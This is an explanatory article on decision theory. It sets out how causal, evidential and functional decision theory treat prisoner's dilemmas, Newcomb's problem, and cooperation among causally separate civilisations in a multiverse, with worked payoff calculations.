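# Multiverse-wide prisoner's dilemmas: cooperation problems with distant agents whose choices resemble our own

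## Prisoner's dilemmas, Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

A multiverse-wide prisoner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma among agents in causally separate parts of a multiverse, where each agent can promote the others' values by giving up some of what it values itself. "Multiverse" here means any reality large enough to hold many civilisations out of causal contact, including a single infinite space. The agents cannot communicate or affect one another, so they cannot exchange promises or punish defectors. Their only link may be that they resemble each other. Agents who reason alike may well choose alike, and some writers hold that this gives each of them a reason to cooperate with strangers it will never meet. Whether it does is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. Decision theorists have argued since about 1970 over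 smaller versions of the question, involving two prisoners or two boxes, and writers on the multiverse-wide version use their vocabulary.

### The prisoner's dilemma and dominance

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse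 off than if both had stayed silent.

David Lewis, a philosopher who thought confessing was the rational choice, retold the story with money in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Each player can defect by taking a thousand dollars that lie in plain view, or cooperate by leaving them. A player who cooperates gets nothing for doing so, but the other player then receives a million dollars.

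| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row 1,000,000; Column 1,000,000 | Row 0; Column 1,001,000 |
| **Row defects** | Row 1,001,000; Column 0 | Row 1,000; Column 1,000 |

Dollars stand in for utility, which measures how much an agent values an outcome, whether for selfish or unselfish reasons. Game theorists label a player's four payoffs *T* (the temptation to defect alone), *R* (the reward for mutual cooperation), *P* (the punishment for mutual defection) and *S* (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone). A symmetric two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, and here 1,001,000 > 1,000,000 > 1,000 > 0.

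One act strictly dominates another if it has a better result in every possible state of the world. It weakly dominates if its result is never worse and sometimes better. For Row, the relevant states are Column's two choices. Defecting brings Row an extra thousand in both, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for Column because the game is symmetric.

The players need not want the same thing. In a second example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each can keep the cap or give it away. Suppose each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they exchange caps, each has 2, and if they both keep their caps, each has 1. A player who keeps one cap and receives the other has 3, and a player who gives and receives nothing has 0. This prisoner's dilemma arises entirely from a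 difference in tastes. Recognising it as one doesn't require comparing Bill's satisfaction with Rose's, because the definition depends only on how each player ranks their own outcomes.

Even a principle that looks as safe as dominance needs a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so not studying dominates. This reasoning is absurd because studying makes passing more likely, so he should not treat passing and failing as fixed when he compares the two acts.

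That restriction can be stated in more than one way. Dominance reasoning might be sound whenever the act does not *cause* the state, or only when the act is not even *evidence* about the state. The choice between these restrictions rarely matters in ordinary life, because an act is mostly evidence about the things it causes. It does matter in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

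### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds a thousand dollars. The other is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

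| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box alone** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Take both boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, with the predictor's forecast in place of Column's choice, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are essentially the same. Taking both boxes is better by a thousand in each column. The forecast has already been made, so the agent's choice cannot cause it. Under the causal restriction, dominance therefore applies and the agent should take both boxes. But the choice is very good evidence of the forecast, so under the evidential restriction dominance does not apply. People who take one box can expect about a million, while people who take both can expect about a thousand.

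A Newcomb-like problem is any decision with this feature: an act is evidence about something valuable that it does not cause.

### Three formulas

In all the competing theories about such cases, the agent maximises an expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of possible outcomes weighted by probabilities. These probabilities are credences, the agent's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

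Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. Lewis later gave it the following form:

$$U(a) = \sum_{K} P(K)\, u(a \wedge K)$$

Each *K* is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The probability *P*(*K*) is unconditional, so the agent uses the same weights to assess every act and ignores any evidence an act would provide about which hypothesis is true.

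Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is the view that an act should be judged by how good the world can be expected to be, given that one performs it:

$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here *o* ranges over outcomes, and *P*(*o* | *a*) is the credence in the outcome conditional on the act. The weights shift from act to act, and they shift for any reason that makes the act informative, causal or not. (The formula needs *P*(*a*) to be above zero. An agent already certain that it will not do something has no conditional credence to work with.)

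Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Written as a sum, their rule is:

$$F(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(D = a))\, u(o)$$

*D* is the output of the agent's decision procedure, understood as a mathematical function, for the situation the agent is in. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to some value, recomputes everything that depends on that variable, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT with the same operator, but a CDT agent sets the variable for its physical act and recomputes only the effects of that act. An FDT agent sets the output of the function itself, so the output of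 anything else that computes the same function changes too.

They explain the kind of dependence they mean with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and imagining one of them green gives no reason to imagine the other green. When an FDT agent imagines acting differently, it keeps the first kind of link and drops the second.

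Using the formula means imagining something impossible, because a function that outputs "cooperate" on some input does so by logical necessity and could not output "defect" instead. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for reasoning about such impossibilities. They assume that the agent is given a graph of what depends on what, and they call working out such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

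The three theories agree in everyday decisions. For the student with the exam, studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing, so all three formulas favour studying.

### The three theories on Newcomb's problem

Let *r* be the predictor's reliability: the agent's credence that the forecast matches the choice, taken to be the same for either choice.

An EDT agent who takes one box has credence *r* that the million is there. One who takes both has credence 1 − *r* that it is there, and has the thousand for certain. So

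$$V(\text{one}) = r \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both}) = (1 - r) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000 × *r* exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.5005. At *r* = 0.99, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 11,000. At *r* = 0.5005, both are worth 500,500.

A predictor barely better than a coin toss would meet this threshold, as Lewis pointed out for the general case. If the predictor foresees one choice more reliably than the other, the threshold applies to the average of the two reliabilities and is one half of (1 + the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million). Equivalently, the agent should take one box if doing so raises its credence that the opaque box is full by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With 100,000 in the transparent box, the required rise would be 0.1 and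 the threshold for *r* would be 0.55.

For a CDT agent there are two dependency hypotheses to consider. Either the opaque box is full and will stay full whatever the agent does, or it is empty and will stay empty. Let *p* be the agent's credence that it is full. Then

$$U(\text{one}) = p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$U(\text{both}) = p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing wins by a thousand at every value of *p*, and the calculation does not include *r*, so the result holds even if the predictor is perfect. On this view, an agent who took one box and found a million in it would still have done better to take both. A CDT agent who understands its own habits will be nearly sure that the box is empty, and such agents average 11,000 against a predictor with *r* = 0.99. Defenders of the theory accept this figure but deny that it shows anything wrong with taking both boxes.

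An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of its decision procedure. The predictor has a model of that procedure, so if the procedure outputs "one box", the model very probably did too, and the box is probably full. If it outputs "both boxes", the box is probably empty. The expected value is therefore *r* × 1,000,000 for one-boxing and (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same values, so the threshold for one-boxing is also the same.

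But the agreement depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. In the smoking lesion, a standard test case, smoking does no harm, but a lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. On the usual account, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion doesn't compute or model anyone's decision. If a Newcomb predictor similarly relied on a trait that was merely correlated with one-boxing, an FDT agent would take both boxes however high *r* was.

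EDT recommends one-boxing only if, at the moment of choosing, the choice still gives the agent evidence about whether the box is full. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that the choice and the forecast both result from the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who already knows those beliefs and desires may learn nothing further from the choice itself. Its credence that the box is full is then the same whichever choice it supposes it makes, so EDT favours two-boxing, as CDT does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several objections, including that real agents seldom know their beliefs and desires that well.

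### The dilemma against a copy

In this variant, an exact copy of the agent takes Column's place. The copy has the same beliefs and makes decisions in the same way. It sits in another room, and both players know all of this.

Whichever choice an EDT agent conditions on, it is certain that the copy makes the same choice. It therefore considers only two of the four cells, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The first pays 1,000,000 and the second pays 1,000, so the agent cooperates.

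A CDT agent includes all four cells in its calculation, however sure it is that the two choices will match. Its only dependency hypotheses are "the copy cooperates regardless" and "the copy defects regardless". It excludes "the copy will do whatever I do" because that would describe a causal influence, and the agent knows there is none. If its credence that the copy cooperates is *q*, cooperating has an expected value of *q* × 1,000,000, and defecting has an expected value 1,000 higher. The agent therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1,000. Both can foresee this, but each believes, correctly if CDT has the right account of "what would have happened", that cooperating would only have reduced its own 1,000 to 0.

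An FDT agent treats the players in the two rooms as computing the same function. If the function's output is "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 1,000,000. If the output is "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1,000. The FDT agent therefore cooperates. The EDT agent also cooperates, but it does so because its own cooperation would be evidence that the copy cooperates too.

Exactness is not essential to the evidential argument. The 2019 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the evidential comparison for any two players whose choices are informative about each other. If *s* is the agent's credence that the other player will make the same choice, whichever choice that is, then cooperating is worth *sR* + (1 − *s*)*S* and defecting is worth (1 − *s*)*T* + *sP*. Rearranging, an EDT agent cooperates when

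$$s > \frac{T - S}{(T - S) + (R - P)}$$

With Lewis's payoffs this is 0.5005 again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a common textbook choice, it is 5/7, or about 0.71. The smaller the gain from mutual cooperation relative to the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, the closer the resemblance has to be. Lewis thought that an ordinary fellow prisoner who is not a twin might well pass the lower threshold, and that below it the theories do not conflict, since an EDT agent would defect too.

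In these arguments, "correlation" means how much more likely one agent should think another is to cooperate if the first agent cooperates than if it defects. This is a relation between credences, not a frequency counted over many rounds, so two choices can correlate even if each player chooses only once and nobody ever sees both results.

Suppose the copies are imperfect, and a great many of them are scattered through regions that no signal from here will ever reach. Suppose also that their values differ from ours, as Bill and Rose want different caps, and that each could help the others by sacrificing a little of what it wants. Does the fact that they reason somewhat as we do give anyone a reason to make that sacrifice? If it does, when did the game begin, given that no player did anything to cause the resemblance?

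## How a dilemma between civilisations that never meet is modelled

The dilemmas of Lewis and of Bill and Rose have two players each. A multiverse would hold a vast number, and the more players a game has, the less they need to resemble one another for cooperation to be worthwhile. The usual illustration is a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on twenty friends and colleagues and described in *Scientific American* in 1983. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the essays in which he introduced the word "superrationality", his name for cooperating because similar reasoners will probably reach the same decision.

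### Twenty letters

Oesterheld (2017) restates the game in a simpler form in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. According to the letter, the organiser chose these twenty because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

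| | The other 19 all answer C | The other 19 all answer D |
|---|---|---|
| **You answer C** | $38 | $0 |
| **You answer D** | $43 | $5 |

This is a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating (C) gives a benefit to others and defecting (D) gives a smaller benefit to oneself. If *j* of the others answer C, a player gets 2*j* dollars for answering C and 2*j* + 5 for answering D. Answering D always earns $5 more, so a CDT agent defects. Twenty CDT agents therefore get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each if all had cooperated.

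An EDT agent needs one more number: Δ, the correlation between her own choice and each other player's. Choosing C rather than D raises the number of cooperators she expects among the others by 19Δ. Each of them is worth $2 to her, and C costs her $5, so she cooperates when

$$19 \times 2 \times \Delta > 5, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \Delta > \tfrac{5}{38} \approx 0.13$$

Exact copies would give Δ = 1. Δ is also well above the threshold for a player who thinks that her choosing C raises each other player's chance of cooperating from, say, 40% to 60%.

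With *N* other players the threshold is 5/(2*N*), so it falls from 0.83 with three others to 0.0025 with a thousand. With only one or two others, no correlation is high enough, because even universal cooperation would pay less than the $5. A correlation far too weak to matter in a two-player game can therefore matter a great deal if it holds between one person and each of a thousand others.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty real participants defected, and some of the six who cooperated had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One of them didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. The most instructive answer among those that Oesterheld reproduces came from a man who assumed that everybody else was going through the same thoughts as he was. He noticed that he leaned towards cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven people would cooperate,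 worked out that defecting would then pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He used the resemblance to forecast the others' choices, but held that forecast fixed while making his own. An EDT agent would make two forecasts, one assuming that she cooperates and one assuming that she defects.

### From bank accounts to values

Oesterheld proposed that agents scattered across a multiverse are already in a game like this. Instead of a bank balance, each has a value system, meaning whatever it wants more or less of in the world, including parts it will never see. He called the resulting cooperation multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Later writers mostly call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

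His example is a woman who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little of it is left. She can carry on and gain 1 unit for her values, or put the same effort into a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about those things. Somewhere else, another agent cares about art and interesting experiences. Her world has plenty of both, but also wars, loneliness and many miserable animals, which she could do something about while giving up little of what she wants. Each has run into diminishing returns on her own goal and could serve the other's with little sacrifice.

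If they were the only players, and the artistic one also had the choice between 1 and 100, each would get 101 for defecting alone, 100 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating alone. These payoffs have the same order as those in Lewis's game, but the stakes are smaller. An EDT agent in either position cooperates when Δ exceeds 1/100.

Describing a benefit to someone else as 100 units suggests that we can measure different agents' satisfaction on a common scale. Oesterheld assumes this for the example, but the dilemma does not depend on this assumption, and neither did the exchange of caps.

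*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of Oesterheld's idea from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, says that an agent cooperates by taking other value systems into account and helping them where it can do so efficiently. It defects by pursuing its own values with no regard for anyone else's. A cooperating agent helps whichever values it is best placed to help, and expects the agents best placed to help its own values to do the same, even if they are not the ones it helps.

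CLR also distinguishes this from acausal trade, in which two parties each model the other's decision procedure in enough detail to establish that their own cooperation secures the other's, which may take a superintelligence. In the multiverse-wide dilemma, an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what everyone who reasons as it does will decide. This is less demanding because the agent does not have to model any particular stranger, but more demanding because its decision has to be evidence about agents who are similar but not identical to it, and who want different things.

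The alien version of the dilemma appeared before Oesterheld's paper, in *Babyeater’s dilemma* (Giles, 2011), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Giles imagined a future humanity that knows exactly what it values and has worked out that advanced civilisations end up with one of ten utility functions, all equally likely. A civilisation that pursues its own function in its own region scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the other nine. A compromise strategy scores 3 by all ten. Every civilisation cares about what happens in distant regions as much as at home. With ten worlds, one for each function, each civilisation gets 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 if all pursue their own functions, and 10 × 3 = 30 if all compromise.

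By the same numbers, a lone defector gets 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 and a lone cooperator gets 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A civilisation loses 7 at home by compromising, and it gains 2 whenever another civilisation compromises. An EDT agent therefore compromises when 18Δ > 7, or Δ > 0.39. One commenter on the post thought this was too much correlation to expect from aliens. He argued that the reasoning humans would use to settle such a question is extremely complicated and that small differences in it could flip the answer, so there was no reason to think that aliens would reason similarly enough. Others doubted that a compromise worth 3 to everyone would exist, and none would between a civilisation that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible.

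### Who can take part

Oesterheld gives five conditions that an agent has to meet before cooperating with it can do any good.

The agent must care to some extent about states of the world, and not only about its own experiences or conduct. Many people who don't call themselves consequentialists meet this requirement. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. People who follow strict rules also often care whether others follow them. Someone who will not lie usually also dislikes a world full of lying, and a distant agent could in principle reduce the amount of lying.

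An agent must also care about what happens where the other cooperators are. An egoist, or someone who cares only about her own planet, gains nothing from help given elsewhere. Most people's behaviour suggests that they care much less about distant places, if at all, since they give more readily to local charities than to foreign ones that would do more good.

To help a civilisation, other agents must be able to find out what it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. A future that reflected all of them except something as minor as our dislike of repetition could consist of one excellent experience replayed until the end of time. If he is right, strangers who try to work out our values from first principles will mostly fail to help us. Oesterheld replies that a crude picture of someone's values is still better than none, and that helpers don't have to match the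 values of one chosen species. They only need to promote values close to those of many cooperators. The strength of this reply depends on how values are distributed. If they form tight clusters with nothing in between, help that narrowly misses a cluster benefits nobody.

Each side must be able to help the other. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who have a flourishing civilisation and sophisticated views on decision theory, and who care only about Namuhs. Namuhs cannot exist under our laws of physics, so we could do nothing for them, however closely their reasoning matches ours. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want new theorems but have probably already proved any we could offer.

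Last, there have to be gains to share. Suppose a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples live in separate universes, and each owns a hundred tons of steel. Any steel the queen turns into staples is as large a loss to her as it is a gain to the king, so they can't both benefit. If each gets more efficient at a product the more of it they make, mixing production leaves both worse off than if each had made only the product they wanted. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare. Most resources are better suited to some goals than to others, and many goals do not exclude each other as paperclips and staples do.

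### Perfect correlation

Suppose *n* agents meet all these conditions and their choices match perfectly, so that either all cooperate or none does. Each can produce either *b*_own for its own values or *b*_other for the values of each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. Suppose also that the agents' values are independent, so that helping one neither helps nor harms the rest.

If an agent defects, everyone defects, and its values get *b*_own. If it cooperates, there are *n* cooperators, each of whom has a *k*/*n* chance of picking it as a beneficiary. Its values can therefore expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*_other, which is *k* × *b*_other. So cooperation pays when

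$$k \times b_{\text{other}} > b_{\text{own}}$$

The total number of agents has cancelled out. With *k* = 1, an agent should help a random stranger's values whenever it can do more for them than for its own. The suffering-reducer should therefore give up 1 to provide 100, or even 1.01. Oesterheld concludes that an agent's own values get no priority over those of the other cooperators.

He grants that perfect correlation is unrealistic and that only a tiny share of civilisations may ever consider the matter, but he argues that even a tiny share can be a large number of agents. If 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us, the rest may still number a billion, and if our cooperating makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Free riders benefit too, but this is no objection, because helping them takes nothing beyond what we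 had already decided to give.

### Agents who share one's values

In a large enough multiverse, some of the ten million additional cooperators will be other suffering-reducers. When one of them cooperates, she stops reducing suffering and starts building a society full of art and science. Our own suffering-reducer counts that as a loss and needs to subtract it from the gains the other cooperators bring.

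The following derivation is simple arithmetic on Oesterheld's set-up with *k* = 1 and is not a result from his paper. There are *n* agents and *m* equally common value systems, so *n*/*m* agents hold each system. A defector produces *b*_own for her own value system, while a cooperator produces *b*_other for one of the other *m* − 1 systems, picked at random. Δ*o* is an agent's correlation with an agent who has other values, and Δ*s* is her correlation with an agent who shares her values.

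There are (*m* − 1) × *n*/*m* agents with other values. Each is more likely to cooperate by Δ*o*, and one who does cooperate has a 1/(*m* − 1) chance of helping one's own value system. The factors of *m* − 1 cancel, and the expected gain is (*n*/*m*) × Δ*o* × *b*_other. The cost has two parts. One gives up *b*_own oneself, with certainty. And each of the *n*/*m* − 1 others who share one's values becomes more likely, by Δ*s*, to give up *b*_own as well. Cooperation therefore pays when

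$$\frac{n}{m}\,\Delta_o\, b_{\text{other}} > \left[1 + \left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right)\Delta_s\right] b_{\text{own}}$$

With one agent per value system, *n*/*m* is 1 and the condition becomes Δ*o* × *b*_other > *b*_own, as in the two-player case. With perfect correlation all round it becomes *b*_other > *b*_own, which is Oesterheld's result for *k* = 1. And when *n*/*m* is very large, the 1 in the bracket stops mattering, and what remains is

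$$\Delta_o\, b_{\text{other}} > \Delta_s\, b_{\text{own}}$$

The table shows the gain and the loss for several values of Δ*o* and two population sizes, assuming ten value systems, *b*_own = 1, *b*_other = 100 and Δ*s* = 0.01.

| Agents | Δ*o* | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 500 | 1,001 |
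| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00005 | 500,000 | 1,000,001 |

In the top row, strangers with other values correlate with us a tenth as strongly as strangers who share our values, and the gain from cooperating is ten times the loss. When they correlate a hundredth as strongly, the gain and the loss are nearly equal, because *b*_own is also a hundredth of *b*_other. The gain then falls short by only 0.99, which is the agent's own sacrifice minus a rounding term, and adding more agents does not change this.

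The last two rows show where the appeal to large numbers fails. A vast population makes an agent's own local loss negligible, so even very weak correlations can justify a sacrifice. But it also multiplies the losses among like-minded agents by the same factor as the gains from everyone else. If Δ*o* is too small a fraction of Δ*s*, cooperating is a mistake, and the resulting loss is a thousand times larger in a population of a billion than in one of a million.

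The model can include free riders, because Δ*o* and Δ*s* can be averages over groups in which nearly everyone has a correlation of zero. If the share of such agents is the same in both groups, their ratio doesn't change, and the only difference is that it takes more agents to make the local loss negligible. With Δ*s* = 0.01 and Δ*o* = 0.001, just over 110 agents are enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If both correlations were ten thousand times weaker, it would take about 1.1 million.

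Johannes Treutlein's more general model, in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), is consistent with this. In it, an agent's expected utility is what the agent produces for itself plus *n* − 1 times the average it expects any other player to produce for it. When *n* is large, the first part becomes negligible. A compromise then benefits an agent if the expected gains from players with other values outweigh the expected losses from players with its own, each weighted by how common the agent believes that type of player to be. An agent certain that all the others share its values has nobody to trade with. The model has no separate term for correlation, but Treutlein argues that the same weights can include doubts about whether others are similar enough. Multiplying each type's share of the population by the correlation with that type turns his condition into the one above.

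Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil work through an example with less generous payoffs in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*. Each of a million agents can take $1 for its own values or have $3 spread evenly over everyone's. Ten thousand agents hold each value system. An agent's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if they share values and by 0.001 if they don't, so the correlation ratio is a half. Defecting then brings the agent's values about $21, almost all of it from agents with the same values, while cooperating brings about $30, almost all of it from agents with other values. The two options break even at a correlation ratio of about a third, which is again roughly what an agent gives up divided by what it provides. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that only the correlation ratio matters in a large population, and they describe its size as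 highly contested. Nguyen thinks it is high enough to favour cooperating.

It may be low, because an agent who shares our values resembles us in at least one way that the others do not, and may therefore resemble us in other ways too. How strong either correlation is, and whether anyone could know, are hard questions.

All these calculations also assume that the value of each agent's contribution doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. This holds for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, but not for someone who wants to raise average happiness, because the effect of one more happy society on the average depends on all the others. Oesterheld's example is an agent who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the multiverse and has no use for a second one, so helping her requires guessing what everyone else is doing.

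### How many players there are

The case for a large *n* rests on cosmology, and several claims of very different standing tend to travel together under the word "multiverse".

The best-supported hypothesis is that the universe extends beyond what we can see. We see only as far as light has had time to travel since the Big Bang. That limit is centred on us, and an observer in a distant galaxy would have a different one. CLR remarks that it would be a strange coincidence if everything that exists ended exactly at our limit. Nguyen and colleagues expect space to be many times the size of the observable part even if it is finite.

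However, they do not think a finite universe is sure to contain enough agents for the argument to matter, because estimates of how often intelligent life arises vary so widely. By the thresholds above, a few hundred civilisations could suffice if the correlations between them are around 1%, but not if the correlations are a millionth.

An infinite universe is a bolder claim. Nguyen and colleagues call it very plausible, and Oesterheld quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that the infinite model was both the simplest and the most popular. The evidence is indirect. Astronomers find that space is flat, or too close to flat to tell the difference. In the simplest models, flat space goes on forever, while space with a slight positive curvature closes up on itself, as the surface of a ball does in two dimensions. Every measurement has a margin of error, so astronomers can't rule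 out a curvature smaller than that margin. The claim that the universe is infinite is therefore an extrapolation from models that fit what they see. If it is true, there is no shortage of agents, but both sides of the inequality become infinite, and we need further assumptions to tell which is greater.

Cosmic inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists believe took place in the very early universe. In the theory of eternal inflation, the burst stops in some patches but never everywhere at once. Each patch becomes its own universe, and ours is one of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe the theory as popular among cosmologists, but nobody has observed another patch. According to Oesterheld's summary, the patches could differ in their physical constants and even in their number of dimensions, so many may have no inhabitants, and others may have inhabitants we could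 help no more than we could help the Namuhs.

Any of these would supply large numbers, but we can't be sure of any of them, so Oesterheld adds an argument from stakes. Somebody who gives only a 50% chance to many other civilisations existing should still choose mainly as if they do, because her decision is evidence about much more in that case. (He makes an exception for people who care about average welfare, who have more influence in a small universe.) The argument is sound, but it only magnifies whatever the correlation ratio implies. If someone's Δ*o* is too low, cooperating would do the most damage in the large worlds.

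Everett branches are a different sort of multiverse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the number of branches keeps growing. Physicists disagree about the interpretation, and the informal polls that Oesterheld cites, the most recent from 2006, put support between 10% and 50%. If it is right, we have an enormous number of near-copies in branches that separated from ours a moment or a century ago, and our choices surely correlate with theirs. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, agents that similar to us probably want much the same things as we do, so they add far more to the loss side of the inequality than to the gain side. The agents whose help would be worth having are mostly in branches that separated from ours long ago, or in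 regions of space that never shared a history with us.

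## The evidential case for cooperating

People who favour cooperating in a multiverse-wide dilemma usually start from two premises. The first is that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose. The second is that evidence about outcomes the agent cares about should count in its decision, even if the decision doesn't cause those outcomes. It follows that the agent should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn it had chosen. If enough distant agents resemble it, and each can help it a lot while giving up little, that act is cooperating.

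### Why a choice is news

Ordinary statistics supports a modest version of the first premise, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a simple model of it. Suppose an unknown share of some population would cooperate in a certain dilemma, and one member, who thinks herself typical, is making up her mind. If she cooperates, she has seen one more cooperator than before, so she should raise her estimate of the share. Say that her earlier knowledge was worth as much as watching 2*a* other members, half of whom cooperated. Her estimate becomes (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1) if she cooperates and *a*/(2*a* + 1) if she defects. The difference is the correlation between her choice and any other member's:

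$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2a + 1}$$

If her earlier knowledge is equivalent to ten observations, Δ is about 0.09. With a thousand it is 0.001, and if she knows the share exactly, her own choice gives her no evidence about anyone else. Neal, a causalist, accepts that a person's choice can be evidence about what others choose, but thinks this evidence gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

His model treats the agent's choice as one more observation of a member of the public. Evidentialists often think she learns more from it than that, because she also sees the reasons behind it. A child who carefully divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can know what other careful children will get without polling the class. Hofstadter used this example to argue that his letter called for reasoning rather than free choice, so whatever answer one player reached by reasoning, the others would reach too. Oesterheld prefers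 to argue from similar ways of thinking, since no organiser has certified that distant strangers are rational.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), who criticise EDT, present a defence of the second premise in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They say that an agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act should look only at the worlds in which she performs it. In the game with twenty letters, suppose a player expects 12 of the other 19 to cooperate if she does, and 8 if she doesn't. She then expects $24 from cooperating and $21 from defecting. A CDT agent with a single forecast of 10 cooperators compares $20 with $25 and defects. The evidentialist expects neither sum, so she sees no reason to base her decision on either. She treats her cooperation as evidence that more of the others will cooperate, without claiming to influence them.

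### From two prisoners to a multiverse

The philosopher Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that two rational prisoners who know each other to be rational can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently. Of the two outcomes left, both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Terence Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981) added an account of what "if I had chosen otherwise" could mean. We normally imagine choosing differently while the past stays the same. Horgan argued that in Newcomb's problem we may instead hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, so that if we had chosen differently, the predictor would have forecast differently. Oesterheld credits both philosophers with making the basic argument for cooperation before Hofstadter, who extended it to a large group and named it in 1983.

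John Leslie applied the idea across cosmic distances in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, published in *Mind* in 1991. He imagined people with exact doubles in a far-off region. Someone who kills a bird with a stone can be confident that her double has killed one too, although neither affects the other. Because Leslie's doubles do whatever we do, the example shows how a choice could be evidence about a place it cannot affect, but not how strong that evidence would be if the distant agents only resembled us.

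Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains the fullest treatment of this idea that Oesterheld knew of. Drescher calls it subjunctive reciprocity, uses it to justify much apparently altruistic behaviour, and points out that the agents one helps need not be the agents who help in return. He also discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but does not connect it to subjunctive reciprocity.

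In essays from 2010, Paul Almond considered correlations between our choices and those of other civilisations, and observed that "lack of knowledge is power". Oesterheld illustrates this with a case where information would help any one player who had it but hurts the group when all of them have it. A postal worker who can predict the answers in Hofstadter's game almost perfectly tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. Each player then learns almost nothing about the others from her own choice, so each defects and the prediction comes true. They would also defect if he told them that everyone else was cooperating.

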